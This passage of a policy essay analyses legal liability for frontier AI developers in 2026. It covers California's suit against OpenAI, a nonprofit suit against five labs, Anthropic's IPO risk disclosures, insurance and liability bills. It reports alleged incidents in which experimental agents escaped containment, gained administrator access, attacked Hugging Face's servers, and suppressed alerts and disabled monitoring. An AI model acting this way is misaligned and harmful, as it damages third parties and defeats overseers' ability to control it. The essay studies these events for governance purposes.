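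OpenAI's lawyers therefore had good reason to expect trouble, but the company also had non-legal reasons to act. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents compromised its own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A company in that position needs better containment even if nobody can sue it, though this explains the August pauses only if OpenAI had discovered the problem by then. OpenAI had also confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June, so it had investors to reassure. Some of its staff were alarmed too, and Bonta's complaint quotes current and former employees who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

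Anthropic's response does not help to separate these explanations. It took similar steps in August without a state lawsuit. The incidents alone might have prompted those steps, but so might the risk of being sued by any of the three organisations it had just admitted to breaking into. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports Bonta's statement in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

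The size of OpenAI's response is better evidence of its motives. For a company in a close race, holding back a major training run probably costs far more than compensating Hugging Face would, so OpenAI would be unlikely to do it just to reduce a damages award. It might do so to avoid a court order that restricted its testing for much longer, but it would also do so if its managers believed they had lost control of their agents. The second explanation requires fewer assumptions. Liability more plausibly influenced the steps that would look good to a judge, such as commissioning an independent report and notifying the affected organisations, though customers and reporters would have wanted those too.

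Whatever the motive, the August measures did not solve the problem. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and about three weeks later an agent got past its network controls. Some of the work Anthropic halted was safety testing. Pausing such tests prevents accidents during them, but the developer learns less about what its models can do while the pause lasts.

### California's case against OpenAI

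Six weeks before the suit, California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that developers have a legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, whether in testing or after release. This principle underlies the suit, but no American statute states it so plainly, so he had to fit it into two older claims.

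The first claim is public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's argument that unsafe testing puts companies, public bodies and anyone online at risk, and that this danger outweighs the testing's value to society.

Bonta complains that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately removes them in experiments. There is good reason to remove them, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses every request involving hacking. Developers' own frameworks call for such tests both with and without safeguards. The state's case is stronger if it accepts that OpenAI had to test the models without safeguards and argues that the company therefore needed much better containment and monitoring.

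California has won a nuisance case against manufacturers before. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in older houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million to fund the cleanup. According to Bonta, OpenAI also knew of a danger and went ahead. But the lead paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has already repaired its test environment, so a court has nothing left to abate. Bonta anticipates this argument by alleging that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July.

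The argument over abatement gives a developer a reason to fix a danger before anyone sues. The more thoroughly OpenAI had repaired its containment by November, the harder it would be to persuade a judge to order further changes. Expected liability could have encouraged the summer's measures in this way, though no document yet shows that it did.

The second claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a business practice as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that a customer relied on the statement and lost money. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's list of offences, which includes "misleading statements to consumers and the public", deficient safety procedures, and testing a dangerous product without oversight.

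The two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, would each owe $2,500 per violation. If a court counted only the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents, the penalties would total about $400,000. If it counted every misleading communication, the total could be far larger. California courts counted violations that way in a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million. The Unfair Competition Law can therefore punish a company much more severely for what it told the public about its testing than for the failures themselves.

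The injunctions the state wants could affect OpenAI more than the penalties. An injunction has to be specific enough for OpenAI to know what would violate it, so a judge can't just order the company to test safely. The judge would need rules on isolation, monitoring and when to stop an experiment, and the most convenient source would be the rules OpenAI has written since July. By adopting them, the court would give legal force to the defendant's own standards, much as judges did with employers' complaints procedures.

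### Why the case does not depend on SB 53

SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, including when it uses its models internally, and had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Yet Bonta cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute on the title page of his complaint. He mentions neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework in the first eight paragraphs, which set out the core of the case. He uses the allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies to support his claim that its assurances were misleading.

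The older laws suit Bonta better. SB 53 provides for penalties but not for the orders he wants. OpenAI could also argue that an attack on one company's servers fell far short of the statute's definition of a catastrophic risk. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify. Bonta would first have to show that the framework covered the experiment, and OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a developer can contest such a point.

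He could still invoke SB 53 later, because a practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks some other law. But the most important enforcement action so far against a frontier developer over its testing rests on laws that applied before any framework was compulsory. OpenAI could have faced both claims even if it had deleted its framework in June, as long as it had made the same assurances elsewhere.

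Less than a week after the nonprofits filed suit, International Business Times UK reported that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law or created a nuisance.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

The four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until early 2026. The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but as private plaintiffs they can't collect its penalties, and they ask only for an injunction.

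Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. Fear of an AI catastrophe does not count as such a loss. In 2023, California's Supreme Court made the requirement easier for campaigning organisations to meet. It held that the cost of countering a practice can count if an organisation bore it to further an existing mission and not to prepare the lawsuit. The nonprofits will have to show that the developers' conduct forced them to bear such costs.

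In the complaint, Platkin LLP also ties relatively small incidents to very large dangers, moving within two paragraphs from a bypassed paywall in Georgia to the possible death of everyone on the planet. The incidents do show that models act in ways their developers did not intend, which the larger fear depends on. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is, and a judge asked to restrain five companies will want evidence that falls between the two. The four incidents that the opening paragraph lists after the Hugging Face attack all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX has to rest on other facts.

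### How safety statements become evidence

Both complaints use the developers' own statements as evidence against them, but in different ways. Bonta focuses on OpenAI's public assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. He then says that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. According to the complaint, as reported by International Business Times UK, OpenAI's models had also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

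The nonprofits focus on warnings, quoting Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI will go "really, really badly", Mark Zuckerberg's concern about keeping humanity in control of superintelligence, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. They argue that companies that believe such things should not continue. Bonta uses warnings for a narrower purpose. CBS News notes his allegation that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it hard for the company to call this attack unforeseeable.

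| Statement | What the plaintiffs want it to prove | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI misled the public | The state must show that the words were specific enough to be false |
| OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks | The attack was foreseeable | Warnings also make the public harder to mislead |
| OpenAI's October report on agents that suppressed monitoring alerts | The danger continues | It is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in July |
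| Remarks by Altman in 2015 and Elon Musk in 2014 | The companies know that AI is dangerous | Both men were speaking before OpenAI existed |
| Amodei's 25 per cent estimate | Anthropic knows that AI is dangerous | It concerns the future of AI, not the models Anthropic tests now |

The assurances are the strongest evidence in the table. Courts usually dismiss vague claims, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, as sales talk that nobody relies on. But a claim of "constant oversight" can be checked, because logs and staff rotas can show whether anyone was watching. If the state wins on this point, developers' lawyers will look for similar phrases in their companies' frameworks and blog posts. A company could then either monitor its experiments constantly or remove the claim, and removing it would cost much less.

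A developer's warnings about dangers are evidence that it foresaw them, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. But securities law requires it to disclose serious risks when it sells shares, so it would struggle to stay silent. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's prospectus because such disclosures are evidence of foresight.

Executives have more freedom over what they say in interviews. Amodei doesn't have to give a probability of disaster, and a cautious lawyer would now advise him not to. If he took that advice, the public would lose some information, but much less than if Anthropic stopped publishing its test results, because chief executives' forecasts reveal little about whether a particular model is safe to run.

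The October and November reports matter more to safety. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites both OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and the research paper on supervising more capable models. Other developers could use both findings, because their agents may do the same. California's rule on later repairs might stop the state from using OpenAI's new safeguards as evidence that the company was at fault in July, but it offers less protection to reports that explain why the safeguards were necessary.

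### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. OpenAI also says it has investigated openly since July. In its statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it lists a detailed technical report, an independent report it commissioned, notices to the affected organisations, stronger safeguards across its research systems and a framework for finding and disclosing further misbehaviour.

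The facts partly support this. Anthropic has had several incidents, and the problem extends beyond American developers. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions a claim by the Canadian developer Cohere that an Alibaba model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a contained test. But no other developer is known to have had an attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face, so Bonta had an ordinary reason to begin with OpenAI. He had also said he was looking at Anthropic.

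Being one of many offenders is a weak legal defence. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* was held liable even though hardly anyone else supplied radios. The argument might carry more weight when a judge decides on a remedy, because if only OpenAI had to slow down its testing, less careful competitors could overtake it and the public might be no safer. But that concern supports similar orders against the others, or a statute, rather than leaving OpenAI alone. Bonta and attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress for such a statute in September.

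California also has financial reasons to be cautious. According to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times, the state's AI industry had attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state might therefore accept a mild settlement. But it has now sued a company it profits from, so developers have less reason to dismiss its threats.

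### Publishing reports and withholding documents

OpenAI says it has been transparent, while Bonta alleges that it has stonewalled. He says it answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had said in October that it looked forward to working with his office and would provide information about the incident.

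Both sides have an interest in their version, and no judge has examined the subpoenas or the replies. Companies often negotiate for months over what a subpoena covers, and Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena. Still, the two accounts can largely be reconciled. A company chooses the scope and wording of a report it publishes, while a subpoena demands the emails in which staff argued about the risk, and those could show who ignored the early signs. The documents Bonta describes receiving were ones OpenAI had already shown to someone outside the company.

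The theory that liability discourages disclosure predicts only some of this behaviour. The July announcement is weak evidence because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI could not have kept it secret. The October report is a better test because it concerned OpenAI's internal use of agents, which outsiders would have struggled to discover, and OpenAI published it while California and the FTC were investigating the company. California was quoting the report in court about six weeks later. Lawyers who cared only about reducing liability would have wanted to withhold it, so something else evidently influenced OpenAI's decision. Its researchers may have insisted on publishing, or its managers may have feared that a leak would be worse.

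Legal risk seems to have affected companies' disclosure of details more than their disclosure of general findings. A general finding that agents can disable monitoring is embarrassing, but it identifies no victim or date. With a complete list of incidents, the state would know which organisations to contact and have a basis for counting violations, and each organisation would have grounds for a claim. Independent researchers and other developers need many of the same details to learn why containment fails.

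OpenAI's case shows how disclosure can backfire. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When Bonta announced the suit, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial.

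Suppose one developer records every time an agent contacts an unapproved address and finds 80 cases in a year, while another records only successful attacks on outsiders and finds two. The first looks forty times worse, even though it monitors its agents more closely and may be safer. If states use such totals in press releases, developers will have a reason to define incidents narrowly or monitor less closely. A common definition set by a regulator would remove much of that reason, because developers could no longer improve their figures by changing what they count.

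Bonta's suit may eventually show how candid OpenAI's reports were. If it survives the early motions, discovery will let the state compare the published reports with what staff wrote in June and July, including any warnings the reports left out.

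## What developers tell investors, insurers and legislators about liability

Developers also discuss liability with investors, insurers and legislators. Investors want to know what lawsuits could cost them, insurers decide whether to cover some of that cost, and legislators can increase or abolish liability. A company's statements to them are evidence of how seriously it takes liability, but it chooses its words to win their money or votes.

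### Anthropic's warnings to investors

The fullest statement so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to go public. Under *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, it would sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, raising roughly $59 billion at the midpoint.

American law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks to its business. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic listed 88 risks over 93 pages. The list began with the behaviour of its models, which Anthropic said had already acted in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed".

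Anthropic's agents can keep deep access to a customer's systems and work largely alone, sometimes for days. Free Press Journal reports that they might delete data or make payments that are difficult to reverse. Anthropic warns that the resulting claims could be large and hard to predict, because courts have not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, or when they bind the customer who deployed it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company also says customers might sue even if they had configured or supervised the agent themselves. The possible harms include injuries, damage to expensive equipment and the release of hazardous substances.

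Most such accidents would fall far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's lawyers evidently expect legal trouble from a wider range of events than the company's safety framework has to cover.

Contracts give developers limited protection from liability. Anthropic caps its liability in its agreements with customers, but tells investors that the caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over autonomous agents. A cap binds only those who agreed to it, so if a customer's agent breaks into a stranger's server, the stranger can sue for the full loss. Even against customers, courts often refuse to enforce a cap if the company was grossly negligent. Anthropic has also taken on some of its business partners' risk. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company disclosed uncapped indemnities, which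 are promises to cover another party's legal losses without limit.

Anthropic also described its safety measures as a risk, mainly a commercial one. It said they "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

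These warnings could make it easier for Anthropic to be careful, because a shareholder who loses money when the company delays a model will struggle to claim that it failed to disclose the risk. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law makes it hard for shareholders to challenge how directors strike that balance. But neither the warnings nor the corporate form requires Anthropic to delay anything.

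### How far to trust a list of risks

Companies write risk factors to protect themselves from lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement omits an important fact, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Omitting a risk can therefore cost a company far more than the small expense of listing it.

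Suppose that soon after the offering an AI agent destroys a hospital chain's records, and Anthropic's shares fall by 20 per cent. Investors who bought $59 billion of new shares would lose about $12 billion, probably far more than the hospitals. If Anthropic had said nothing about agents, those investors could sue for much of their loss, but its lawyers can point to the first item on the list.

The length of Anthropic's list of risks is weak evidence, because companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The rocket and AI company SpaceX used 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. On his blog thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly boilerplate. He thinks Anthropic played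 down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

The list also has a narrow purpose. Harm to other people belongs in an investor prospectus only if it could also lower the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

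Shortly before the filing, The State of AI, a commentary site, wrote that talk of existential risk had done Anthropic little harm for five years and had helped its brand, but that the company would be legally accountable for what it said in a prospectus. This is right, but investors sue over dangers that a company hid or minimised, and hardly ever over dangers it exaggerated, so a warning in a prospectus is weaker evidence than a reassurance.

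Admissions about the past are more reliable than either. Courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something as only a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this ground over a privacy flaw in Google's social network. This may be why Anthropic wrote that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in harmful ways.

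In a November addition to the filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It had narrowed that threshold in July, which made crossing it less likely. No framework statute, including SB 53, requires a developer to publish such a forecast. Securities liability may have prompted this one, because an investor would want to know if new safety obligations were about to apply to the company's main product.

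The evidence for this is circumstantial. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews these filings, often ask companies to expand their discussion of risks. But National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* cautions that companies also revise filings because of business developments or their own choices about disclosure. Anthropic may simply have learned something new about its models in October.

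### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful customers less, require precautions as a condition of cover, send inspectors, exclude dangerous activities or refuse to insure a company. American boiler insurers did much of this in the nineteenth century. Their engineers inspected customers' boilers for cracks and corrosion, and a factory owner who ignored their advice risked losing the policy.

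Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. The premium corrects this only if it rises and falls with the risk, so the insurer has to know what the company is doing. In *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers protecting directors and officers from shareholder suits did little to monitor the companies they covered or to improve how those companies were run. An insurer that can charge a high enough average premium may not find inspection worth the cost.

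Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, bases his proposal on nuclear power in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). American law requires nuclear operators to buy liability insurance. A pool of insurers provides it, and the pool's engineers inspect the plants. Trout proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, and would have to carry liability insurance.

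Insurers usually set premiums from past claims. They cannot do this for disasters that almost never happen, so Trout expects them to study how such accidents could happen, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation. Compulsory cover would also address the judgment-proof problem, up to the limit of the policy. In a race between developers, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to move fastest. Compulsory cover would add a second assessment of the danger from an insurer, which has its own money at stake and no reason to share the developer's optimism.

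Frontier AI lacks much of what makes the nuclear arrangement work. No American law requires developers to insure against catastrophe, and courts have yet to decide who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Inspectors can compare a reactor with others of its type over decades, while a developer may replace its best model within months. Most of the few people who could judge a developer's containment measures work for developers. Insurers depend on most customers having no accident in any given year, but a flaw in one model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

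Even the nuclear evidence is hard to interpret, because a federal regulator also inspects the plants and can shut them down. Trout does not present insurance as a substitute for regulation. He has proposed that the government itself insure developers against losses too large for any private insurer, and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk it poses. The fees would give developers a financial reason to reduce risk before a disaster, but if the estimates were inaccurate, the fees would be too.

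### The cover that developers can buy

Anthropic told investors that its insurance may be inadequate for claims arising from its models. It said that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for a catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes the company calling the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving". Sellers reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the cost of insuring its directors and officers has risen.

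The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy told the paper the figure was much lower. Either amount is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from the general liability policies that ordinary businesses buy. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI with regulators in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, though few policies contain them yet. The broadest exclusions apply to any claim "arising out of" AI-generated output, which could include losses only incidentally connected to AI. If these exclusions spread, a business whose AI agent injures someone may have no insurer to pay the claim, and will have more reason to demand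 that the developer cover it.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but the terms suit frontier models badly. Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, and Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control any given output. These conditions could in principle encourage businesses to choose simpler, better-understood systems, but a frontier developer cannot meet them.

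Insurers also have little influence over a very large company through the price of insurance. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $500 million and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year of paying the full amount. If better containment halved that chance, the insurer's expected costs would fall by $5 million a year, so it could not afford a discount much larger than that. The discount would not persuade the developer to spend $20 million a year on containment. The insurer could make containment a condition of the policy, but only a developer that badly wanted the policy would comply.

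Anthropic may not want insurance badly enough to accept an insurer's inspections. In June 2026 it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures thezvi quotes, so it could pay a $500 million claim itself. But it has also committed to spend far more than it holds, mostly on computing, so victims of a catastrophe would have to compete for the money. Smaller developers and the businesses that use the models depend more on insurance, so an insurer's conditions are more likely to change their behaviour. Unless the law makes insurance compulsory, insurers are unlikely to regulate the largest developers.

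### Lobbying over liability

Developers have taken different positions on bills that would change their legal exposure.

| Bill | Effect on liability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Penalties for releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Opposed | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Penalties for breaking the developer's own framework | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Supported | Signed |
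| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Protection from liability for some catastrophes | Reportedly supported | Reportedly opposed | Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315 |

OpenAI argued in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 could slow innovation and drive companies out of the state, and that Congress should regulate risks to national security. In a letter that July, Anthropic asked legislators to drop penalties for inadequate precautions where no harm had occurred, and to rely on liability after a catastrophe. Under this approach, a court would consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had to pay.

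Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted some of these ideas in August. His amendments stopped the attorney general from suing over careless practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for liability instead of direct regulation, on terms that would have made its own framework valuable evidence in court. It reasonably explained that nobody yet knew which precautions to require, but a company confident in its safety plan would also expect to do well under those terms.

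Illinois bill SB 3444 would have limited AI developers' liability for disasters, where that liability could be largest. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed the bill, which covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that had published reports on its safety practices would have been liable for such a disaster only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, according to WIRED.

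The bill would have created strange incentives. Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, leaves a gap in its containment and an agent escapes. The developer could owe the full amount under ordinary negligence law if the agent does $200 million of damage, but would owe nothing if it does $2 billion. The bill would also have directly rewarded defensive documentation, because the published reports would not have had to be good enough to prevent the disaster.

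The best argument for such a bill is that one ruinous judgment could destroy a company that took ordinary care, and that fear of one might keep useful models off the market. Legislators could address this by capping damages, as nuclear law does, which would still leave developers liable up to the cap.

Companies do not usually lobby over a rule they expect to cost them nothing, so developers' lobbying on liability is good evidence that they take it seriously. It is much weaker evidence that liability changes their safety practices. Suppose one developer expects a new liability rule to cost it $50 million a year in settlements and plans to change nothing, while another expects to spend the same sum on safeguards to avoid being sued. Both have the same financial reason to oppose the bill, so a legislator could not tell from their lobbying which one planned to add safeguards.

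Support for a bill is just as ambiguous. Anthropic was already publishing a framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law was less of a burden on it than it would be on a rival without one. Anthropic may also have thought the bill was good for the public. Its stance on SB 3444 is slightly more informative because it opposed a protection that would have covered its own models, but that position also suited its reputation.

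### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, who defended SB 53's flexibility, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license private organisations to write safety standards and inspect developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that earned a certificate would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. The government would supervise the private organisations and could revoke the licence of one that ignored a developer's failings. The developers it had certified would then lose their protection.

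The strongest argument for Ball's scheme is that it gives developers a reason to accept outside oversight. Unlike a framework duty, it would reward a company for meeting a standard that somebody else wrote. Private bodies could also revise their standards faster than legislatures and hire specialists at salaries that governments rarely pay. Offering developers protection from liability for misuse is sensible because they cannot watch everything their customers do and the law on misuse is especially uncertain.

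However, developers would choose and presumably pay their certifiers, as banks paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008. A certifier that failed too many models would lose customers. The threat of losing its licence is meant to prevent lenient certification, but a government might hesitate to revoke the licence if that would strip several major developers of protection at once. Certified developers would also have less financial reason to take precautions the standard left out. The law would require courts to accept the standard even if it proved weak, which goes further than judges' deference to employers' complaints procedures.

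California's SB 813, a bill Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar idea. An early version let a certified developer use its certificate as a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. Legislators later changed the bill, so that version is evidence of what its backers wanted but does not settle what a certified developer can rely on in court today. A developer would have that defence only if the law expressly provided it. Otherwise, a certificate would be treated much like industry custom, as evidence of reasonable care that does not guarantee protection from liability.

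### Strict liability for the most dangerous systems

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the reckless development of advanced AI, wants to increase developers' liability. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre proposes a way to do this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The law would treat building and running AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable, all in one system, as an abnormally dangerous activity. Everyone responsible for such a system would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Weaker, narrower or less autonomous systems would remain under the ordinary rules, which Aguirre describes as safe harbours.

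Its main attraction is that it would influence what companies build as well as how carefully they build it. A developer could escape strict liability by selling a capable tool that acts only when a person tells it to. Regulators would not have to specify the right test or safeguard, whereas Ball's scheme needs a certifier who knows what good practice is, and nobody yet knows that for loss of control.

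Under the proposal, harm would still be hard to trace to a model, damages could still be too large to pay, and developers would dispute how their models should be classified. Personal liability for executives might help with the problem of unpayable damages, because executives would risk their own savings long before the company ran out of money. But it would also give them a strong reason to avoid written reports of problems.

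Of the two proposals, certification makes more sense for dangers that specialists can already test for, such as whether a model will help with malware. Strict liability is better suited to dangers they cannot test for, as long as the harm is small enough for the developer to pay for. A legislature could combine the two by letting a certificate protect developers from claims over customers' misuse while keeping them strictly liable for what their own agents do without instructions.
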